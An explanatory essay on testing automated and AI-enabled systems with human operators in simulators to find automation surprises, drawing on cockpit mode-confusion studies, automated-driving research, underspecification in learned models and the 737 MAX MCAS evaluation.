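# Testing AI-enabled systems with human operators before deployment to find automation surprises

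## What is an automation surprise, and what changes when a component is learned?

An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, contrary to what its operator expected. The idea belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Most of the early evidence comes from airliner cockpits, where computers took over much of the flying from the 1980s on. Researchers have since described similar events in operating theatres, cars and air traffic control. One way to look for these surprises before a system enters service is to observe trained operators using it in a realistic simulation. Such a test can find different things depending on where the surprise comes from. Some systems follow rules that engineers wrote, while others contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

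### The basic terms

Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews as new cockpits came into service, summed up pilots' complaints about the automation in three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" The usual definition of an automation surprise, which goes back to Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, covers both actions the automation takes and actions it fails to take.

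*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces an automation surprise to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it will actually do. The gap has no effect at first. Crews usually notice it from the aircraft's movement rather than their displays, when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, there may be little time to recover.

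*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as "the system's manner of behavior". Each subsystem can be in only one mode at a time, but a complex machine has several subsystems, so its full state is a list of all the active modes. The flight guidance system in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) has five main modes for steering left and right and six for climbing and descending, which makes 30 possible pairs, less those that the system's constraints rule out. The same input can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit where pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through one display, on which 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike but mean very different descents.

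Mode confusion is the operator's false belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do. Degani and colleagues trace it to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves, and predicting the result of the next mode change. The literature uses "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" loosely, and Joshi and colleagues treat the second as a more general name for the first. It is better to keep the two apart, because confusion is a belief that can last for an hour without anyone noticing, while a surprise is an event. A system with no named modes can also surprise an operator, which will matter for learned components.

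An operator's expectations come from their mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) attribute mode confusion to inaccurate mental models. Sarter and Woods would add a second cause, displays that don't clearly show what the automation is doing. Even a pilot who understands every mode perfectly needs to know which one is active.

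Mode errors and automation surprises are not rare. Joshi and colleagues cite a survey of 1,268 pilots, published by the Australian air safety bureau in 1999. In it, 73% reported having at some time selected a wrong mode by accident, and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. The figures are old and self-reported, and they are weak evidence of danger because most such events end harmlessly.

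### A climb that the aircraft cannot sustain

In an invented example, a pilot flying at 250 knots selects a climb of 2,500 feet per minute with the autopilot in vertical speed mode. In this mode, the pitch of the nose controls the climb rate and the throttles control the airspeed (Vakil and Hansman, 2000, *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*).

Physics sets a limit on this arrangement. At constant speed an aircraft can climb at

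climb rate = V × (T − D) / W,

where V is airspeed, T thrust, D drag and W weight. Suppose that at full climb thrust the result is 1,500 feet per minute. The autopilot can still deliver 2,500 for a time, but the missing 1,000 has to come out of the aircraft's speed. At 250 knots the loss is about three quarters of a knot every second, or 40 knots in under a minute. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, warns that an autopilot without protection may go on raising the nose in this situation until the wing stalls.

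Many designs therefore include a protection. Sarter and Woods mention automation that changes mode to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration, and the operator's manual *TM 1-1510-225-10* lists an automatic return to airspeed hold as a safety feature. In the example, the system changes to flight level change mode. Thrust now stays at a fixed climb setting, pitch controls airspeed, and the climb rate is whatever results.

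| Moment | What the pilot expects | What the system does | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects the climb | 2,500 feet per minute at 250 knots | Raises the nose, advances the throttles | "Vertical speed", 2,500 |
| Thrust reaches its limit | The same | Holds the climb rate and loses speed | The same label, a falling airspeed |
| Airspeed nears its lower limit | The same | Changes mode and lowers the nose to protect airspeed | A new label, "flight level change" |
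| Next few minutes | To reach the assigned altitude on time | Climbs at the rate the thrust allows | The new label, a lower climb rate |

The pilot gave one instruction, and a minute later the system stopped following it without further input. The information was on the display throughout. Whether the pilot saw it depends partly on how the designers chose to mark the event. FlyByWire, a hobby project that reproduces an airliner cockpit for home simulators, documents a flashing amber box that appears around the vertical speed indication when speed reaches its limit and the aircraft can no longer hold the selected rate. A less noticeable design might change only a few letters at the top of the screen.

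Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding command, when the operator's mental model has gaps, and when feedback is weak. The climb can meet all three conditions even though the protection worked as intended.

### Two kinds of surprise

In the example, the system behaves as designed and the operator's mental model is wrong. Woods and Sarter report that designers tend to respond to such events by saying that the system "performed as designed". This may well be true, but the surprise is still real, and it does not mean the pilot was careless.

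Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested how well airline pilots could explain such events. They asked pilots to explain written cases in which properly functioning automation had done something unexpected, and analysed 178 questionnaires. The easiest case was an aircraft that overshot its approach course after a sharp turn, and 83% of the pilots who received it gave only acceptable explanations. The share was 21% for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions. Flight experience made no detectable difference. The pilots answered on paper and without time pressure, so the results concern what they knew, which is harder to recall during an approach.

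Automation surprises in this literature repeatedly begin when a pilot enters a new altitude while the aircraft is already levelling off at the old one. In Mauro and colleagues' scenario, the aircraft keeps climbing regardless of the new altitude, and about half of the pilots could explain why. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes a real case in which the crew raised the selected altitude from 3,000 to 5,000 feet at that moment. The guidance logic returned to vertical speed mode with a previously selected value, and the aircraft descended at 2,600 feet per minute instead of continuing to climb. Alerts accompanied the mode change, and the crew took over about 1,400 feet above the ground. Sarter and Woods write that in the 1990 crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude within 200 feet of the earlier target, which put the aircraft into a descent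 with idle engines. Ten seconds before impact, the crew understood what had happened. The logic differed, but in each case a rule produced the behaviour, and someone who knew the rule could have predicted it.

The other kind of surprise is behaviour that the designers did not predict either. It can occur even in a system with written rules. Joshi and colleagues used formal analysis and found two ways into a mode that people familiar with the specification had missed. Still, once such a case is found, an engineer can trace it through the rules and say exactly why it happened and when it will happen again.

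The two kinds of surprise may look the same to the operator, but they need different remedies. Better training, clearer displays or fewer modes can close the gap between the operator's mental model and a design that works as intended. But if the designers were wrong about their own system, training operators in the designers' account will only teach them the same mistake.

### Why a learned component lacks a complete specification

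Telling the two kinds apart requires a specification, which is a written statement of what a component must do for each relevant input or state. The specification for the climb might include the rule "if vertical speed mode is active and airspeed falls to its lower limit, engage flight level change". In the logic that Joshi and colleagues analysed, almost all values are true or false or come from a short list of names, so a finite set of rules can cover every combination. Even if the rules are unwise or too numerous for any pilot to remember, an investigator can look up the system's state after a surprise and compare what the system did with what the specification required.

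Now suppose that engineers replace this rule with a learned component. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, on records of past flights to predict when a climb is about to become unsustainable, and they let its output trigger the change of mode. They can still write requirements for its task, such as that it must signal at least ten seconds before the aircraft reaches the speed limit in 99% of such climbs and raise a false alarm in no more than one flight in a thousand. These requirements define how well the component must perform overall, but neither they nor any other document specifies its output for a particular combination of weight, temperature and gust of wind.

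Training does. A program adjusts the network's numbers, written θ, until the average error over n examples,

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is small. Here xᵢ is the record of one flight, yᵢ is what happened on it, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's prediction, and ℓ is the penalty for being wrong. The examples work as a partial specification, since they give the right answer at n points. Everywhere else the output depends on the form of the network and on details of the training. Engineers can print out the finished numbers, and the same input will normally give the same output again. The numbers determine what the component does, but they contain no statement of what it ought to do.

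The difficulty is plainer with camera images. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and no table could list the correct response to every such picture. Engineers turned to machine learning for these tasks because nobody knew how to write the rules.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. They trained models that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets, among other things, the network's starting values. The models scored nearly the same on the standard tests but differed much more under stress tests, such as distorted images or eye photographs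 from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Models with equal test scores can still behave differently. If two models each classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and share none of their 50 errors, they differ in correctness on 100 images. The developers have the answers for those images, but the score doesn't directly limit how far the models may diverge outside the test set. Underspecification means that the developers have several equally good candidates and no stated reason to prefer the one they ship. This is a separate problem from the familiar mismatch between training data and conditions in service, though that mismatch makes it worse.

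Two copies of the climb predictor could therefore pass the same test but change mode at different moments on a hot day at a high airport. A pilot who had learned how one copy behaves would be surprised by the other. The manual would not help, and the designers might not have predicted the difference any better than the pilot. The reply "performed as designed" is also less informative here, since an error within the permitted 1% meets the requirement but may still surprise everyone involved. How often models with equal scores differ in ways an operator would notice is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the task.

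### What a human-in-the-loop simulation adds

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, real people perform a simulated task using the system or a stand-in for it, such as a script or a hidden person. The testers choose the trigger, which is the situation that should bring out the behaviour in question. They also know the ground truth, the actual state of the simulated world, and can compare it with what the operators believed. Sarter and Woods, for instance, had airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events planted to probe their understanding of the automation.

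To score a model alone, developers feed it stored inputs and compare its outputs with known answers. A computer can work through millions of cases at low cost, but the test cannot reveal automation surprises because it includes no operator whose expectations could be wrong. The score also counts errors of the same type equally, whenever they occur. Woods and Sarter point out that the demands on an operator rise as the situation gets worse, so a false alarm during an emergency may have a very different effect in the cockpit from the same false alarm in quiet cruise.

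Monitoring in service covers real operators in real conditions, but it lacks control over events and often a reliable record of what actually happened. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Full-mission simulations show breakdowns between crew and automation directly. In ordinary operation, the same breakdowns appear from time to time, mostly without consequence because skilled crews catch them, but a few end as near misses or accidents. Joshi and colleagues cite a study that found 184 incidents with mode awareness problems in NASA's reporting system, to which pilots submit accounts voluntarily. This count shows that the problem exists, but it can't provide a rate because it omits unreported surprises.

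Some studies fall between these methods. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people along motorways near Eindhoven in a car whose human driver was hidden behind a partition, and asked them to imagine that the car was driving itself. Participants described moments of surprise even though the driving was technically correct and nothing dangerous happened. They were passengers watching a video of animals, with no duty to supervise or intervene, so the result does not carry over directly to a pilot or a controller at work. Because a person did the driving, the study could show what people expect of an automated car, but not how any particular driving software behaves.

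## How does a simulation with operators bring surprises to light?

Testers do most of the work in such a test before the first operator arrives. An hour in a simulator allows time for a couple of dozen planned tasks and questions, so testers need to know roughly where operators get confused and have situations ready that will expose the confusion. They must also decide in advance what a surprised operator would do or say. Sarter and Woods note that research reports often leave these steps out, but their own account of an experiment on the Boeing 737-300 describes them in detail, which makes it a good guide to the method.

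### Collecting reports and choosing what to provoke

The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe in detail occasions when the flight management system had surprised them. This system holds the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it, including climbs and descents. Of the 887 pilots, 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. The most common was a change out of vertical speed mode to protect the airspeed, which is also what surprises the pilot in the invented climb.

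Another 38 reports concerned the way the system calculates and flies a descent. In one, controllers had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent would start, it stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent, the aircraft was so far above its path that the computer took it down at 6,000 feet per minute.

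Only 15% of the pilots replied, but the purpose was to learn what kinds of trouble exist, not how common they are. Sarter then sat in on 15 training sessions with ten crews converting to the 737-300, and late in the course she saw much the same difficulties that experienced pilots had reported. The researchers used the replies and these observations to choose three things to test: whether pilots could carry out standard tasks, whether they understood how the system behaves in different flight situations, and whether they knew what it was doing at a given moment and would do next.

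They had the advantage of an aircraft already in service. For a system that nobody has operated yet, testers have to use reports on earlier systems or start by analyzing the new system's rules, as Joshi and colleagues did.

### Building the scenario

A realistic flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco would probably have produced few surprises by itself. Sarter and Woods regard realism as only the background to a scenario. They added events chosen to trigger the behaviour they wanted to study, rather than hoping it would occur by chance. A flight instructor helped them match each problem to an event. Some of these matches are listed below.

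| What the researchers probed | Event or question during the session | What a pilot with a sound mental model would know |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the thrust | Just before takeoff: how would you abort at 40 knots? | The autothrottle must come off first |
| Effect of a protection | In the climb: what happens if the selected vertical speed is too high? | The system changes mode to keep a safe airspeed |
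| Conditions for a mode to work | Clearance to begin the approach | Without a lower selected altitude, the aircraft will stay level |
| Ways out of a mode | On the final descent: how would you leave approach mode? | Only three particular actions will do it |
| Effect of a partial failure | The testers remove the radio signal that guides the descent | The aircraft goes on descending at its current rate |

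Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, built a scenario around one hidden fault. An Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic leaks 5.4 tonnes of fuel an hour. The A330's fuel system normally runs with almost no help from the crew, but in the scenario its automation fails and masks the leak. The preflight briefing lists one of the two fuel computers as out of service, which the rules permit, and a hydraulic fault included only to distract the crew from the fuel.

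The researchers tuned the leak so that crews would notice it and feel some urgency, yet still have enough fuel to reach several airports. Experts on the A330 helped them develop and check the scenario. Every session ran identically up to the seventh event, and crews could take different courses of action only after it. The researchers observed behaviour throughout but scored performance only from that point. This kind of planning deals with a problem in realistic tests, where operators who make different choices soon face different situations and become hard to compare.

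### Recruiting, running and recording

The participants should resemble the people who will operate the system. Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots. Fourteen flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish a stage of their training for it. With both groups, the researchers could see which problems disappear with experience. All 20 were volunteers, so pilots who felt uneasy about the automation may have stayed away.

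Mohrmann and colleagues also had 20 pilots, but they flew in ten crews of two, none with two captains or two second officers. The invitation mentioned an "observation study" but not the fuel system. All the sessions took place within one week to make it less likely that pilots would hear about the leak beforehand and look for it. Even pilots who have heard nothing know that a simulator session may well include a problem, which can make them more alert than they would be at work.

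In the 737-300 experiment, the instructor sat beside each pilot and played both copilot and air traffic controller. An observer behind them introduced the failures and recorded each pilot's actions on a prepared sheet that set out the courses the flight might take. The flight lasted about 60 minutes, with the simulated aircraft sped up during quiet stretches. The researchers did not film the sessions because airline pilots and their unions would probably not have agreed. They add that a recording cannot make up for not knowing what to look for.

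Most questions came during the flight, when the workload was low, and the simulation kept running. A few had to wait until the debriefing after landing, when the pilots could also ask the instructor about what had happened. In the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this," and added that the situation had never come to mind before.

### What the 737-300 experiment found

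Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, building a holding pattern or entering altitude restrictions. More than 14 pilots did not perform adequately on seven other tasks, including the aborted takeoff.

During takeoff on the 737-300, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff thrust. Below 64 knots it will do so again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who aborts at 40 knots has to disconnect it. At 64 knots its mode changes to "throttle hold", and from then on the levers stay where the pilot puts them. When Sarter and Woods asked for the procedure for aborting at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 pilots listed throttles back, reverse thrust and manual brakes, and did not mention the autothrottle. The other four disconnected it at once, though one of them thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen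 otherwise.

The omission would surprise a crew already busy with whatever made them abandon the takeoff, perhaps an engine fire or an obstacle on the runway. The pilot has closed the throttles and believes that the engines are slowing down. If the levers then move forward again, the brakes have to work against rising thrust, and the crew has only seconds to notice and find the reason. Above 64 knots the same three actions would have been enough, so a pilot could abort correctly at higher speeds many times and never learn that the procedure has a gap.

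The pilots in the experiment said what they would do to abort a takeoff, but none of them aborted one. A pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and stop them. Two pilots suggested holding the levers back by hand, "just in case". Sarter and Woods doubt that they would have done so in a real abort, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. They counted 13 pilots who did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, and another three who knew the facts but failed to apply them. This is good evidence of a gap in the pilots' mental models, but it doesn't show how often the gap would cause an event on a runway.

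Other surprises did occur in the simulator. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start descending. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots failed to answer correctly the question about an excessive climb rate, the situation in the invented example. When the testers removed the radio signal on the final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display from which the indications had vanished.

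### Tracing a surprise to its cause

A list of surprises is of limited use to a designer until the cause of each is known. Likely causes are a display, a rule of the automation or a gap in training. On 11 occasions, pilots in the 737-300 experiment entered new target values but never engaged the mode that would use them. In ten of those cases, they had not pressed the button for one of two modes. Pilots type the targets for these modes into a keyboard unit, but the buttons are on a different panel. Sarter and Woods suspect that this separation contributed to the error. The vanished signal is also a display problem, because the only cue on the main instrument was that something had disappeared.

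The aircraft did not descend in approach mode because the system gives priority to the altitude selected on the panel. This rule is a sensible protection, but many pilots did not have it in mind. A designer could change the rule, or keep it and show more clearly why the aircraft is staying level.

When trainees have a problem that experienced operators don't, training is the more likely cause. Five of the six trainees could not describe how to program a temporary descent to avoid other traffic, while none of the 14 experienced pilots had any difficulty. But seven of the 20 pilots knew no way to leave approach mode, six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, and the researchers saw no major difference between trainees and experienced pilots. The experienced pilots had evidently not learned this from flying the aircraft, perhaps because controllers seldom ask for a turn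 or a level-off so late in a descent.

The causes overlap. Weak feedback from a display keeps pilots from discovering that their mental model is wrong, so the display is partly responsible for the gap in their knowledge. Woods and Sarter warn against fixing only the point where a sequence of events became visible. Moving a label, adding a line to a checklist or sending out a bulletin may help, but it can leave in place the complexity that produced the event. Training managers also told them that the systems take more time to teach than airlines allow. A test report that ends with "train the operators" therefore saves the designer work, but the operators may never get the training they need.

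### More autonomous automation on the Airbus A320

The early experiments all covered one generation of automated cockpits, built to a similar philosophy, so newer designs might have removed the problem. To find out, the two researchers ran a full-mission simulation study of the Airbus A320, then one of the most advanced airliners in service, and published it in 2000. A full-mission simulation reproduces a complete flight, including the cockpit, procedures and communication.

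Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, but trouble seemed to develop differently. On the A320, pilots had more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought this might come from the system's greater autonomy and the tighter coupling between its parts, which means a change in one part affects others.

This fits what Woods and Sarter found about automation that acts without a command immediately beforehand, since nothing then prompts the pilot to check the result. The explanation is tentative because the two aircraft differ in many respects and the experiments used different simulators and scenarios. Even so, a test of highly autonomous automation has to record what operators fail to do, and for how long, as carefully as what they do wrong.

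### What each measure can detect

*Asking for predictions* finds an incorrect mental model before it causes a surprise. Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots which mode labels they expected to see during the takeoff roll. Five named both important ones, 12 named one, and three could not name any. The method takes little effort and gives clear answers. However, the operator also learns from the question that a change is coming and where to look for it, which real automation may not reveal.

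The aborted takeoff shows how strong this effect can be. After the 16 pilots had left out the autothrottle, the researchers asked them directly whether they would disconnect it, and three realised their mistake. If the direct question had come first, the test would have recorded 13 failures, or perhaps fewer, instead of 16. Testers should start with open questions, ask specific ones only later, and score the first answer. Hearing a specific question also better prepares a pilot for the next event that involves the same system, so sensitive questions are best left to the end.

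Testers can question operators by *freezing the simulation*. They stop the flight without warning, blank the displays and ask, for example, which mode is active and what altitude the aircraft is heading for. They then compare the answers with the simulation's actual state. A freeze can detect mode confusion that has not yet had any effect, which no measure of behaviour can do. But the interruption prevents testers from learning how long the confusion would have lasted, and after the first freeze an operator may start memorising whatever the next one is likely to cover. Sarter and Woods saw instructors interrupt training flights to ask questions and found the answers useful, but they consider such interruptions undesirable in a full-mission simulation.

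One compromise is to keep the simulated flight running and ask questions that give pilots few hints about what to check. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which 18 experienced pilots flew an arrival to New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. From time to time, the researchers asked whether the pilots were thinking about the task at hand, the flight ahead or something unrelated. This method detects a wandering mind without drawing attention to any display, but it would not reveal that a pilot who is thinking hard about the flight is mistaken about the automation's mode.

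*Time to intervene* can be measured without questioning the operator. It is the time from when the automation begins to do something the operator should not accept to when the operator acts. It is the measure closest to safety because it can be compared with the time available before harm occurs. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) observed 12 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario. The copilot was a confederate, someone who knows the test plan and plays a part in it. The pilots completed the flight successfully, but how the automation presented feedback delayed their detection of disturbances, and the delay made the disturbances worse.

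The pilots in this experiment rarely diagnosed what had gone wrong, because they had little time and lacked some of the necessary knowledge. A crew can thus recover an aircraft promptly without learning the cause, so their intervention time can be short even though their mental model is still wrong. A long intervention time is also ambiguous, because the operator may have missed the event, misunderstood it or decided that it was safe to wait.

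Eye tracking can separate some of these possibilities, since it shows which indications the operator looked at and in what order. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* argues that eye tracking alone is not enough, because an operator may look at an indication without taking it in, and may know something without having looked directly at its display. For the first point, it cites an experiment that Sarter and others published in 2007. Twenty experienced 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, flew a one-hour scenario between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and tested their mental models after the flight.

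The pilots watched basic flight parameters much more than the indications of the automation's settings. They often failed to check the modes they had selected by hand, and often missed automatic changes. At other times they looked at the new mode label but did not work out how the aircraft would behave. A pilot who never looks at the label may need a more noticeable one, but a pilot who reads it and still expects the wrong thing needs a clearer label, a simpler rule or better training. The researchers could distinguish these two failures only by combining eye data with the other measures.

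*Spoken comments* come naturally when two people share a cockpit, and testers can ask a lone operator to think aloud. Comments may reveal a surprise that does not show in performance. Dong and colleagues mention a driving study by Banks and Stanton in which drivers' verbal reports revealed stress from surprises that their driving did not show. Comments also reveal how people reason. In the training sessions that Sarter attended, discussions with the instructor showed whether pilots could explain their actions or were following recipes. Silence is harder to interpret, especially when the work gets busy and people stop talking. Thinking aloud also gives the operator a second task.

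For *surprise ratings*, operators score how surprised they were, either after each event or at the end. These ratings are the only direct measure of how strong a surprise felt, but operators cannot rate gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of. In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, while only about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods found similar opinions among 737-300 pilots, but then saw more problems, and more serious ones, in the simulator than such answers had led them to expect.

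Mohrmann and colleagues asked their crews to rate workload, fatigue and the realism of the simulator, in case any of these had affected decisions. Without these ratings, researchers could mistake a tired crew for one that did not understand its fuel system.

### How realistic the test needs to be

A part-task trainer reproduces only part of the operator's job. The one in the 737-300 experiment had all the relevant cockpit instruments but did not move, and pilots could not fly it by hand below 1,000 feet. Sarter and Woods decided against a full-mission simulator because access was expensive and they did not need motion or an outside view. They also rejected a simple laboratory task, which would have removed the time pressure and competing duties of a real flight. Their choice seems right for studying how pilots understand the flight management system, since the trainer had to include everything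 that shapes the operator's expectations about the automation, but nothing else.

The experiment did not use a normal crew. The instructor in the second seat carried out instructions but was not there to catch the pilot's errors, as a colleague would have done. Some of the gaps the experiment found would therefore matter less in a cockpit with two regular pilots. Others might matter more, since two people can also confuse each other, and only a full-mission test with real crews can show which. Mohrmann and colleagues included teamwork in their observations because finding a leak among many tanks and pipes may depend on whether both pilots understand the problem in the same way.

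Some questions need a simulation of the whole cockpit from the start. EASA's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025) reports on experiments conducted for the European Union's aviation safety agency in September 2024, in a full-flight Airbus A350-900 simulator in Munich. The experiments examined a proposal for long flights with fewer pilots at the controls at a time. The measures included workload, situational awareness and decision-making, both in normal operation and after failures. When one person may have too much to do, a trainer that leaves out half of the duties will make the workload look manageable even if it isn't.

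Field tests use real roads, real aircraft or a working hospital, so they include influences that no one thought to put into the simulator, and the realism of the surroundings is not in doubt. But testers give up much of their control over events, as they do when they monitor a system in service, and they cannot deliberately cause dangerous events. For example, they can test an aborted takeoff with the thrust coming back in a simulator, but doing so on a runway would be dangerous. A sensible sequence uses a part-task trainer to find gaps in understanding, then a full-mission simulation to see whether crews recover from them, and then field observation to find triggers that the first two omitted.

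### Surprises in automated cars

Unlike pilots, most drivers receive no training in their car's automation. In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. Dong and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that research on surprise in automated driving is still fairly scarce and deals mostly with emergencies and the transfer of control. Pipkorn and others, for example, studied drivers who were supervising the automation when an obstacle suddenly appeared. Victor and others examined how mistaken expectations affect supervision. Banks and Stanton argued that experienced users may be more prone to surprise than novices because they have stronger mental models, which the car's behavior can contradict. If this is right, testing only first-time users will underestimate how surprising a system will be after a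 year of ownership.

Participants in the Eindhoven study by Dong and colleagues had nothing to supervise, but its methods are still instructive. Each participant rode a 17-kilometre route twice, with a screen showing the road and a dummy steering wheel that turned with the real one. Four trained drivers took turns driving behind the partition. They followed a script that included lane changes, overtaking and a sudden slowdown near a speed camera, but traffic made every ride somewhat different.

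The researchers interviewed participants afterwards and identified automation surprises in what they said, without having defined the term for them or asked them to look for surprises. One participant could not understand why the car had braked harshly with no car in front. Another expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle and noticed that it never did. Both kinds of surprise in the usual definition, an unexpected action and the absence of an expected one, therefore occurred on ordinary motorways. Participants tended to notice such mismatches when they had been watching the road and had formed their own idea of what the car should do. Those absorbed in the video sometimes missed a lane change, so inattention can reduce the number of surprises reported.

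On one of the two rides, a wristband vibrated shortly before certain manoeuvres to help participants remember those moments in the interview. Like a tester's question, the vibration also changed what some participants paid attention to. One said it made them look up, and another watched the road most of the time because they did not know when the next warning would come. The ride without the wristband gave the researchers a more natural comparison.

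The video recordings also show large differences between drivers that an average would not show. Participants spent between 0.4% and 66% of a ride looking around for more than three seconds at a time, and those who looked around a lot on one ride tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). Reported distraction was less closely related to time spent looking around, with a correlation of 0.43 on the ride without vibrations and zero on the ride with them.

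## Why can a system pass such a test and still surprise its operators?

Boeing's pilots evaluated the 737 MAX in simulators before the airliner entered service in May 2017. Within two years, a flight-control function they had examined there helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators later obtained Boeing's test records and internal emails, which show what the tests left out and what happened to a result that should have worried the people who read it.

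### What MCAS did

Boeing called the function the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It was conventional rule-based software, with no machine learning. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. MCAS countered the engines' effect by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

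*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes when MCAS activated. MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

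On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an approaching stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

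An Ethiopian Airlines crew faced much the same sequence on 10 March 2019, after their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees. After the second activation, they discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim, and apparently used them. By then, the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows electric trim working again about half a minute before impact, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS then activated once more and the nose dropped.

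Few pilots could have had a correct mental model of MCAS, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had granted Boeing's request to remove the function from the flight manual. Most 737 MAX crews first learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines 12 days after the Lion Air crash.

### What the simulator evaluation left out

During development, Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. Its pilots judged this in an engineering simulator, where testers commanded the stabiliser to move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The testers did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots did not encounter the other effects of such a failure.

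| What the pilots met | Boeing's simulator evaluation | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavy controls, nose moving down | Yes | Yes |
| Shaking control column | No | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeeds and altitudes disagree | No | Yes |
| Repeated activation | Engineers and test pilots discussed it and judged it no worse than a single one | More than 20 times on one flight, four on the other |

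Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser (one that keeps moving without a command). These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four grades, which did not require it to give MCAS a second sensor. The omission in the test helped to justify a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the event.

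The NTSB compared the assumptions with the two flights that crashed and the Lion Air flight just before the first accident, on which the same aircraft had the same fault. The three crews each responded differently, and none began the runaway procedure at the first activation. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight noticed the automatic trimming after several activations and switched off the electric trim. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off for good and landed safely.

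That flight shows that pilots could manage the failure, a point Boeing and the FAA emphasized. A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that MCAS and the trained pilot were both parts of the system. If so, the evaluation should have tested pilots under the conditions in which they would have to intervene. When the column is shaking and the instruments disagree, a crew has to work out which of several procedures comes first. The simulator test presented only one problem, with symptoms that matched a procedure the pilots already knew.

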